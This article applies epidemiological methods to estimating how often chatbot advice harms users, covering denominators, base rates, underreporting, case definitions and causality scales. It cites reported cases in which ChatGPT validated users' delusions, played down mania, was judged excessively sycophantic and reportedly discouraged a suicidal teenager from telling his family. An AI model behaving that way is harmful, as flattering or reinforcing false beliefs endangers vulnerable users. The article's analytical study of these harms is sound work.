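# Estimating How Often AI Advice Causes Harm: Denominators, Base Rates and Underreporting

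## Why a count of reports is not a rate

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about symptoms, medicines, legal disputes, money and private troubles. AI advice is anything such a chatbot tells a user that bears on a belief or a decision, including agreement with something the user already believes. Doctors, journalists and support groups have collected hundreds of accounts of people who came to harm after relying on it. Readers of these accounts will want to know how dangerous the advice is and whether it is getting worse. Answering either question requires a rate, meaning harm per amount of use, but the accounts provide only a count. Epidemiologists, who study how often and why illness and injury occur in populations, routinely turn counts into rates.

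The harms vary widely. One man poisoned himself by replacing his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot invented. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot consistently reinforced the belief. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT in the weeks before his death. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.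 Other accounts are still allegations. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) covers a lawsuit that blames the chatbot's treatment advice for a man's breakdown.

The number of such cases found depends on who looks for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for The New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"* (The Asia Business Daily, May 2026) reports that the BBC confirmed 14 cases of people who said they had become delusional after using AI, while the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 414 cases from 31 countries. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), which surveys harms ranging from eating disorders to violence, calls itself "necessarily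 anecdotal" because nobody had monitored chatbot harms systematically.

Dividing reported cases by users does not give the rate of harm from AI advice. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when the Times counted its 50 crises, which works out at one crisis per 16 million users, but the count leaves out everyone the reporters never heard about. The same article gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is some 11,000 times as many, but it isn't the rate of harm either, because it includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

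### What goes into a rate

A rate is the number of cases (the numerator) divided by the amount of exposure that produced them (the denominator). A case is an event that meets a stated definition of harm linked to AI advice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. An analyst can measure exposure in users, conversations, messages or time. The numerator and denominator have to match, so fifty crises that reporters gathered over several months should not be divided by the number of users in a single week.

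Person-time, the total time for which people are observed, makes the matching easier. For example, 1,000 people followed for six months give 500 person-years. Incidence is the number of new cases per unit of person-time, so if five of those people fall ill, the incidence is 1 per 100 person-years. Prevalence is the share of people, or of conversations, with a condition at a given time or during a stated period. A manic episode that lasts ten weeks adds one case to the incidence but can be counted in ten successive weekly prevalence figures. OpenAI's 0.07% is a weekly prevalence, so multiplying it by 52 would not give the share of people who become psychotic in a year, because many people would be counted more than once.

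A rate based on person-time still depends on whose time is counted. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* compares reports of side effects with the number of patients who had a prescription. It acknowledges that some of those patients never took the drug and that the figure ignores how long the others took it. The number of ChatGPT accounts is a similar denominator, because it counts someone who once asked for a recipe the same as someone who spent eight weeks discussing a secret resistance movement.

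Estimating how much harm AI advice causes requires three more quantities. The background rate, b, is how often the harm would occur among the same people without AI advice. The excess rate, x, is the rate with AI advice minus the background rate. Any answer to "how dangerous is it?" has to include the excess rate, which is negative if the advice prevents more harm than it causes. The reporting fraction, q, is the share of events that somebody notices, links to AI and records where an analyst can count them.

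### From events to reports

With R for the number of reports and T for person-time of exposure, the quantities fit together like this:

R = T × (b + x) × q

Exposure multiplied by the total rate of harm gives the number of harmful events among users, and multiplying that by the reporting fraction gives the number of reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts mix the propensity to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The identity also splits the frequency of harm into the part that would have happened anyway and the part that would not.

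A hypothetical example shows how different rates of harm can produce the same number of reports. Suppose chatbot users accumulate 100 million person-years of exposure in a year, and 10 in every 100,000 would have a mental health crisis that year without AI, for a total of 10,000 crises. Suppose AI advice adds 0.1 per 100,000, or 100 crises, and 0.5% of all crises are recorded as AI-related. That gives 10,100 × 0.005, or about 50 reports, and about 99% of them describe crises that would have happened without AI. If the advice instead caused ten times as many crises, or 1,000, and the reporting fraction were slightly lower, at 0.46%, there would still be about 50 reports.

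The table adds two more worlds with the same exposure and the same 10,000 background crises.

| Excess rate x, per 100,000 person-years | Crises AI advice adds | Reporting fraction q | Expected reports R |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1,000 | 0.56% | 50.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.50% | 50.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.46% | 50.6 |
| 10.2 | 10,200 | 0.25% | 50.5 |

In one of these worlds, chatbots prevent a thousand crises a year on balance, and in another they double the number of crises. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which world they are in. Looking more closely at the total would not help, because R is an average. If the expected count is 50, the yearly count would vary by chance between about 36 and 64 in 95% of years.

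Solving the identity for the excess rate shows where the difficulty sits:

x = R ÷ (T × q) − b

In the second row of the table, the first term on the right is 10.1 per 100,000 and the background rate is 10, so the excess is only 0.1. An analyst who overestimates the background rate by 1% will therefore conclude that AI advice causes no harm. Errors in the reporting fraction, q, can change the estimate even more. Halving q from 0.5% to 0.25% multiplies the implied excess by about a hundred.

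This problem is worst when the harm is common. If the background rate is close to zero, the drug or advice caused almost every genuine case reported, so even a few reports are strong evidence. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* notes that a rule of thumb in drug safety, which treats three reports as worth investigating, came from work on very rare reactions, such as a skin disease with a background risk of 0.00012%. Binge eating has a background risk of 6.6%, so three people on any widely used drug will binge for unrelated reasons. Bromide poisoning is now so unusual that one case after a chatbot consultation is informative, but psychosis and suicide are common enough that hundreds of millions of chatbot users would include many cases even if the chatbots were harmless.

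The identity applies one reporting fraction to every event, but caused and coincidental events may reach the record at different rates. A family that finds weeks of transcripts in which a chatbot encourages a delusion has a reason to call a reporter or a lawyer, while a family whose son used ChatGPT for homework before falling ill may never connect the two. If 20% of caused crises and 0.3% of coincidental ones are reported, then 100 caused crises produce 20 reports and 10,000 coincidental crises produce 30. The total is still 50, but 40% of the reports now describe harm from AI advice, compared with 1% with a single reporting fraction. The reports may therefore be better evidence than the identity suggests, though nobody can say how much better without measuring both fractions.

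A count of zero reports is also weak evidence of safety. If a million people used a new product for a year, and it caused 1 extra case of harm per 100,000 person-years over a negligible background rate, ten people would be harmed. If 0.5% of cases were reported, the expected number of reports would be 0.05, so there would most likely be none. Abraham and colleagues accordingly call the first stage of their scheme for tracking AI harms "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn against reading it as proof of safety.

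### Why rising counts don't settle whether harm is rising

If the 50 reports become 100 the following year, exposure may have doubled, or the reporting fraction may have doubled, for instance after a well-publicized lawsuit. The advice may also have become more dangerous, but in the invented example the background makes up so much of the total that the excess rate would have to rise about a hundredfold to double the count by itself.

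Growth in use certainly explains part of the rise in reports. Weekly ChatGPT users went from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. If the risk per user and people's habits of reporting had stayed the same, that growth alone would have raised the number of reports per week about sixfold. Reporting changed too, and a company that starts looking for harm will find more of it even if harm is no more common. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in early 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and that by November it had begun looking for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

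The unit counted in R also has to stay the same from year to year. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the single entry *Incident 1253* covers the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of a mental health crisis or emotional dependence each week. Another entry may cover only one person. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for US chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Converting entries into instances of harm left the 2024 figure at two but raised the 2025 figure to between 10,014 and 110,025, with two composite entries accounting for nearly all of the increase. They found 77 matches for 2025 in a similar search of the OECD's incident monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed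 duplicates and composite stories.

### The same problem in drug safety

Medicine regulators have faced this problem for decades. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) explains that clinical trials are often too small and too short to catch rare side effects, and may exclude the patients at highest risk. Some of the evidence therefore has to come after a drug goes on sale, from spontaneous reports, which patients and doctors choose to make and which manufacturers must pass on to regulators when they receive them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds about 24 million of these reports in a database with data going back to 1969. Yet the FDA warns that the reports cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market both affect how many come in. Two known patterns are the Weber effect, in which reports rise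 just after a drug's launch and then fall, and the notoriety effect, in which they increase once a newly identified side effect gets attention, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*.

Reading each report carefully and discarding the coincidences helps correct for the background rate. Anderson and Borlak (2011), in *Correlation versus Causation?*, reviewed 226 reports of liver reactions to the painkiller flupirtine and judged the drug a probable or likely cause in only about 20% of them. Their estimate of the incidence fell from 8 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. But experts who judge single cases can be badly wrong. Ueda cites a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients were getting the drug, attributed five deaths to the treatment, although three of those patients had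 been assigned to placebo.

Sorting the reports also does not account for injuries that nobody reported. *Descriptive analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for hypersensitivity reactions* estimates that only 5–10% of adverse drug reactions reach the authorities, and that twofold range is enough by itself to produce the hundredfold swing in the invented example.

Each term of the identity therefore needs its own evidence. Exposure has to come from usage records or surveys, the background rate from statistics on comparable people, and the reporting fraction from checking reports against a systematic search. Good data exist for self-driving cars because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven. There are no comparable records for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues could find no public source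 with complete data even on how many conversations Americans have with chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

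## What counts as a case, and who decides the AI was to blame

An analyst can't look up the number of reports, R, until someone decides which events to count. Epidemiologists make that decision with a case definition, which specifies the person, the exposure, the event and the time window. A definition of chatbot-related psychosis might cover adults who talked to a chatbot for at least an hour a day for two weeks and received a first diagnosis of psychosis within 30 days after their latest conversation.

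Changing any of these parts can greatly change the count. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed accounts submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group. Some people wrote about themselves, others about a relative, partner or friend. The same accounts yield anywhere from 4 to 237 cases.

| Who counts as a case | Cases |
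|---|---|
| Anyone whose form arrived | 237 |
| Only accounts with enough detail, without duplicates | 185 |
| Only people with clear signs of delusions | 102 |
| Only people with delusions and a chatbot that clearly validated their beliefs | 50 |
| Only people who died by suicide | 4 |

A narrower definition can miss real cases. Requiring evidence that the chatbot validated a delusion, for example, leaves out people whose families never saw the conversations. Researchers also have to decide whether the worsening of an existing illness counts. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* has separate categories for chatbot use that sets off new symptoms and use that worsens existing ones.

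The time window is just as hard to choose. Among the accounts that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months, so a limit of 30 days from the first conversation would miss many of these people. Counting the 30 days from the latest conversation instead would include every crisis a daily user has.

A total may not mean anything without a clear definition of a case. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes an analysis of "35 reported instances" of psychotic symptoms linked to AI, but the 35 are publications. They include a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students, a paper on 38 psychiatric patients, a review of news stories about 36 cases, and a few opinion pieces about no particular patient. The 38 patients together count as one instance, while someone whose case was reported in both a medical journal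 and the newspapers could be counted twice.

### Judging a single case

A case definition identifies events in which a chatbot was involved, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot's advice caused them. Drug-safety specialists have two common methods for judging causation, and *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) sets out both in full.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its international drug-monitoring program, devised the WHO-UMC system. It has six categories:

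- **Certain:** the timing fits, nothing else can explain the event, it responded plausibly when the patient stopped the drug, and it is a specific, recognized disorder. If necessary, it also came back when the patient took the drug again.
- **Probable:** the timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient's response to stopping was reasonable. Re-exposure isn't required.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event.
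- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation.
- **Conditional:** the assessor is waiting for more data.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it.

The Naranjo scale instead adds up points from ten questions. Scores run from −4 to 13, with 9 or more meaning "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful". The questions about timing, re-exposure and alternative causes count the most.

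*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a bromide poisoning in enough clinical detail to make it a good test case. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, and the normal maximum is 7.3. He began hallucinating and tried to escape from the hospital, but he improved over three weeks of treatment and was still well, without antipsychotics, two weeks after he left.

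Blaming ChatGPT for his psychosis requires showing that the bromide caused the psychosis and that the advice caused him to take the bromide. The table applies the Naranjo questions to each causal link. The last column applies them to advice, although the scale's inventors designed it for drugs.

| Question | Did bromide cause the psychosis? | Did the advice cause him to take bromide? |
|---|---|---|
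| Earlier conclusive reports? | Yes, +1 | No, 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes, +2 | Yes, by his account, +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | Yes, +1 | Doesn't apply, 0 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | Not tried, 0 | Not tried, 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | None found, +2 | Unknown, 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | Not tried, 0 | Not tried, 0 |
| Was the exposure at a toxic level? | Yes, +1 | Unknown, 0 |
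| Did a larger dose make it worse? | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Similar reaction in the past? | No, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Objective evidence of the event? | Blood test, +1 | Blood test, +1 |
| **Total** | **8, probable** | **3, possible** |

The first link scores 8, one point short of "definite", only because nobody gave him bromide again. Under guidance from LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-related liver injury, assessors may award the two points for re-exposure anyway if the link is well known and a trial would be unethical. That would raise the score to 10. The man also had a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychiatric symptoms by itself. Counting it as an alternative cause would lower the score from 8 to 5, which is still "probable".

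The second link is much weaker because Eichenberger and colleagues never obtained the chat log. If the log showed ChatGPT recommending bromide as a food ingredient to a man who had never thought of it, the dangerous advice would count as a toxic exposure, an assessor could rule out other causes, and the score would rise to 6, or "probable". If it showed that he had already chosen bromide before asking about it, the score would drop to −1, or "doubtful". When Eichenberger and colleagues put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. That makes the man's account more plausible, but it doesn't establish what he asked or read. Under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor could defend either "possible" or "unassessable".

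Even a transcript doesn't always settle whether the chatbot was to blame. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. In his transcript, ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose beliefs and played down the possibility of mania, even after he had reached the hospital. Shah and Morrin still consider the drugs the more likely cause of the illness. But he also turned down an antipsychotic in the emergency department and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The case against the chatbot is much stronger if the event being counted is the refusal of treatment rather than the mania.

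Re-exposure is also hard to interpret. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her delusions cleared up in the hospital. She then went back to using the chatbot intensively, and three months later the delusions returned. With a drug, this would look like strong evidence that the drug was to blame, but her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had slept badly while traveling. Pierre and colleagues add that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that its role may have been coincidental.

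The result therefore depends heavily on the question about alternative causes. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* gives a Naranjo score of 4, or "possible", for a patient who became psychotic on a tuberculosis drug, because other drugs might have been responsible. Answering that question the other way would raise the score to 7, or "probable". People who become psychotic after long chatbot sessions have often slept little, taken drugs or been ill before. Under the LiverTox instructions, a risk factor doesn't count as an alternative cause, but it isn't obvious whether sleep loss is a risk factor or an alternative cause.

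### What the 185 accounts can show

Morrin and colleagues had pairs of clinical raters read the 185 usable accounts, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand, and code what each one described. A third rater settled disagreements. The study did not try to decide whether chatbots were to blame. The raters found clear delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all accounts mentioned social isolation, and about one in six mentioned the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

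The raters often disagreed about the delusions. Before the third rater stepped in, each pair had given the same answer for 70.8% of accounts, which leaves about 54 accounts in dispute. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck, since two people who tick boxes at random will sometimes tick the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

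A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for delusions was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. The raters beat chance by about 32 percentage points out of a possible 61. *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions* lists the usual convention, under which a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".

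Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. For harm to other people, agreement was 93.5% but kappa was only 0.27, because raters who almost always answer "no" would agree most of the time by chance. Kappa was also low, at 0.35, for whether an illness was new. So the finding that 44.9% of accounts described a suspected first episode of mental illness is less reliable than it looks, and people worried about chatbots are likely to repeat it.

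Specialists who assess drug reactions don't reliably do better, even with medical records in front of them. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four experienced raters apply the WHO-UMC system to 48 hospital cases. Kappa was 0.61 overall but ranged from 0.33 to 1.0 across pairs of raters. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17.

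High agreement wouldn't show that the accounts are true, either, because both raters read the same unverified story. The form's questions also influenced what people reported. The version for relatives and friends includes a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the people with delusions. The same version has no question about earlier diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in only 8.9% of second-hand accounts, compared with 54.7% of first-hand accounts, so the combined figure of 32.4% is probably too low.

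Morrin and colleagues describe their results as "preliminary signal detection", meaning a reason to look further, and don't claim to establish prevalence or causation. Their denominator is people who found a support group's website and chose to report harm, so the finding that 55% of the accounts described delusions doesn't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. A causal claim would need some idea of what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, which retrospective accounts with no comparison group can't provide.

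The dates support only cautious conclusions. Only 86 accounts include a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 ChatGPT gained memory across conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree. They also mention that growing use might explain the pattern.

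The collection period could produce much the same peak even if the risk had not changed. The Human Line Project gathered these accounts between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. Suppose that harm began at a steady rate and that people reported it at a random point between two and eight months later. A form open from the start of August to the end of January would then receive 72% of its cases from the second and third quarters of 2025, 21% from the first and 6% from the fourth, because people would have reported most older cases before the form opened and most newer ones after it closed.

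The real delays are unknown, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the April changes. Leaving the form open for longer would help, because a peak caused by a product change should stay in mid-2025 as new accounts arrive, while a peak caused by the collection period would shift later.

### How incident databases build their entries

Analysts who want broader coverage than a single support group often use public incident databases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, in April 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. Much of the sixfold difference in incidents probably comes from how the two databases create entries.

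*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs the database's human editors to treat each article or document as a report and each underlying event as an incident. Abraham and colleagues counted 5,300 reports for 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the bromide case has five reports. Before creating an incident record, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The causality scales also try to answer this counterfactual question, but editors have to answer it from public allegations, which the database does not independently verify.

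The guide also has rules for most of the things that could inflate a count. A lawsuit over a known event belongs with the existing incident. A safety test that harmed nobody is not an incident, and a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases should go into a separate category called "issues". When editors can't establish an event's date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of an article, so some old harms will look recent.

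Incident 1253 in the AI Incident Database, which covers OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis, is hard to reconcile with these rules because it records a company's statistic, not an identifiable event. However, its incident date, October 27, 2025, is about a year earlier than the current version of the guide, and the guide allows exceptions. The entry's four reports include a story about Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and the New York Times investigation that discusses Adam Raine. Raine's death has its own entry, with eight reports, so anyone who adds up entries may count him twice.

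The OECD monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to determine whether they should be merged. The system collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage will likely be recorded as a separate event. If a family sues six months after a death, the lawsuit could easily be counted as a second incident.

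The labels can also be wrong. The OECD's monitor has an entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, about a study of Danish psychiatric records. The study identified 38 patients and could not establish cause, as Abesadze and colleagues note in their summary of it. The monitor nevertheless counts the whole study as one "AI Incident", with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. Safety tests can be mislabeled too. A test in which researchers pose as a suicidal teenager harms nobody, so under the OECD's definitions it should be a hazard at most, but the label depends on how a language model classifies the news coverage.

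Combining databases adds more duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, AIAAIC, without removing incidents that appear in more than one, so the total should not be read as a count of failures. The duplicates matter less for the paper's purpose, which is to classify how organizations respond to AI failures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws 1,331 child-related incidents from the same three sources and includes a similar warning about its total. It also notes that slow harms, such as growing dependency, rarely produce a single event to report.

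### What reaches the news

Both databases depend heavily on journalists, who do not choose stories at random. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News and found 71 articles about 36 separate cases. Nearly all the coverage came from a four-month period that began in September 2025. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete information, or 57%. Chung and colleagues call these 61 "cases" in their summary, but there were only 36 cases, so the percentage must refer to articles. A death covered by ten outlets therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital stay covered by one. The search also favored suicide, since three of its five supplementary queries included suicide or self-harm as search terms.

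Of the 61 articles, 34 included chat logs or screenshots, but only one cited police or medical documents. The most common causal wording was "alleged", used in 33 articles, though 45 pointed to the AI system's behavior as the cause. An assessor would be unable to answer most of the Naranjo questions from these articles, particularly the one about alternative causes.

Suicide accounts for 57% of the news articles but only about 4% (4 of 90) of the second-hand accounts that the Human Line Project collected. Reporters are more likely to cover a suicide than a lost job, and a support group's form probably attracts families who are still looking for help, so neither figure is an estimate of the share of AI-related crises that end in death.

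## Measuring how many people were exposed

An analyst can define exposure, the denominator of a rate, in as many ways as they can define a case. They could divide by everyone who ever opened an account, by only the people who followed the chatbot's advice, or by one of several options in between.

Suppose that ChatGPT's health advice harmed 1,000 people in one week of July 2025. That number is invented, but some of the denominators come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's usage records. It reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that month, who sent 18 billion messages a week. About 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. The other figures in the table are based on assumptions: a billion registered accounts, five messages per conversation, advice in half of the health conversations, and users who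 act on that advice one time in five.

| Denominator | Size in that week | Cases per million | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1 billion | 1.0 | How common is harm among everyone who ever signed up? |
| Weekly users | 700 million | 1.4 | How likely is a user to come to harm in a week? |
| Conversations | 3.6 billion | 0.28 | How often does a conversation about anything lead to harm? |
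| Conversations seeking health advice | 205 million | 4.9 | How risky is it to ask about health? |
| Conversations in which ChatGPT gave advice | 103 million | 9.7 | How risky is the advice? |
| Advice acted on | 21 million | 49 | How risky is it to do what ChatGPT recommends? |

The highest rate is about 175 times the lowest, even though the same 1,000 people were harmed in every row. A company that wants its product to look safe can truthfully quote the rate per conversation, and a critic can just as truthfully quote the rate per piece of advice followed.

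The choice of denominator also affects comparisons. If people use one chatbot ten times as often as another, the first can cause harm in a smaller share of conversations and still harm a larger share of its users. Similarly, if a company trained its chatbot to decline half of all health questions, chosen at random, the rate of harm per question would fall by half. The rate per piece of advice would stay the same, because the advice it still gives is no better.

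When harm develops gradually, the time people spend as users is a better denominator than a narrower count, such as the number of people who followed a recommendation. The narrower count suits the case of the man who swapped his table salt for bromide, since he says he consulted ChatGPT and then acted. But someone whose delusion grew over eight weeks of encouragement had no single recommendation to follow or ignore. Many such conversations start with physics or the stock market, so a denominator restricted to people seeking mental health advice would leave out some of the people in the numerator.

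### What the companies publish

Total user counts are the broadest denominators and the easiest to find. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from just over 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google reports monthly users instead. Its Gemini app had 950 million in July and more than a billion by August 11 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*).

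A monthly user count can't substitute for a weekly one. If an app has a billion monthly users, and half open it every week while the other half open it on one day a month, only about 617 million people will use it in a typical week. The split for Gemini could be different, so there is no reliable way to convert its monthly figure into a weekly one.

Both figures count users of chatbot apps, so they leave out people who get AI answers from a search engine. Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries in a chatbot style, had over a billion monthly users in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Someone who types a symptom into Google and follows the AI's answer has received much the same kind of advice as a ChatGPT user.

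Adding the three services' audiences together doesn't work either, because many people use more than one. The combined audience could be anywhere from 1.2 billion, if everyone who uses Google's two services also uses ChatGPT, to more than 3.2 billion, if nobody uses more than one service. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 72% of Americans who had used chatbots for health information had used ChatGPT, 47% had used Gemini and 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. Those shares sum to 134%, so adding up each product's users would overstate the number of people by at least a third.

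Counting only ChatGPT users avoids the overlap but misses a growing share of the total. The data firm Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). If the numerator includes harm from any chatbot, a ChatGPT-only denominator overstates the rate, and the error grows as ChatGPT's share falls.

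The number of accounts also differs from the number of people. A person with one account for work and another at home may count as two users, and a family that shares a login counts as one. Children are especially hard to count because *How People Use ChatGPT* left out users who gave their age as under 18, and most of the surveys below cover only adults, but some of the best-known cases involve teenagers.

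Figures for messages are older and scarcer. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives a total of 2.5 billion a day for July 2025, which agrees well with the 18 billion a week in OpenAI's study. The weekly figure works out to about 26 messages per weekly user. If people still wrote as many in December 2026, ChatGPT would receive about 4.4 billion messages a day, but users who joined later may well write less. More recently, OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google handles queries, according to Schwartz's (2026) *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. This claim is harder to use because, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out, OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

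The lower rows of the table are even harder for outsiders to fill in. Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that only the vendors have usage data, which they treat as commercially sensitive. Even the vendors usually can't see whether someone took the advice after closing the app.

### From weekly users to person-time

Background rates of illness normally come per person-year, so the exposure term, T, has to be in person-years too. The simplest method treats every weekly user as one person exposed for one week. With A₁ for the number of users in the first week of the year, A₂ for the second and so on:

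T = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₅₂) ÷ 52

The number of person-years in a year equals the average number of weekly users. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for every week, so an analyst has to estimate the missing weeks. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, just over 900 million in late February 2026, about 1 billion in September and 1.2 billion from early November. Linear interpolation between these figures gives an average of about 1 billion weekly users for 2026, or about 1 billion person-years.

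Using the latest figure for the whole year would overstate exposure by 20%, which can be enough to reverse the conclusion. In the earlier invented example, this error would lower the total rate of crises from 10.1 to 8.4 per 100,000 person-years. Because 8.4 is below the background rate of 10, the analyst would conclude that chatbots prevent crises.

A second error is to treat exposure as ending with the week. If a case definition accepts any breakdown within 30 days after a conversation, someone who uses a chatbot once a month could become a case on almost any day of the year but would add only 12 weeks to the denominator. The formula would understate this person's exposure by a factor of more than four. To match the numerator, the denominator should include the 30 days after each use, which requires records of individual users rather than weekly totals.

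The formula also gives the same result for a billion people who use ChatGPT all year as for two billion who each use it for six months. If the rate of harm per person-year were the same in both cases, any one user's chance of being harmed during the year would be half as large in the second.

Estimates for a single country need further steps. For the United States, Mengesha and colleagues took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live there and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms to account for other chatbots. Their estimate rises from about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

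The second number is about nine-tenths of the US adult population, which is hard to believe. Dividing by market share counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. The American share is also uncertain. Outlook Business attributes 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily prompts to the US, or 13%. Americans may write fewer messages than other users, but if 13% were also their share of users, the estimate would fall by more than a quarter.

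Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether exposure was growing. A constant error matters little for that purpose because it cancels out, but it remains in an estimate of the rate itself. The error also may not be constant, since the share of people who use several chatbots may have grown along with the market.

### How many people ask for advice

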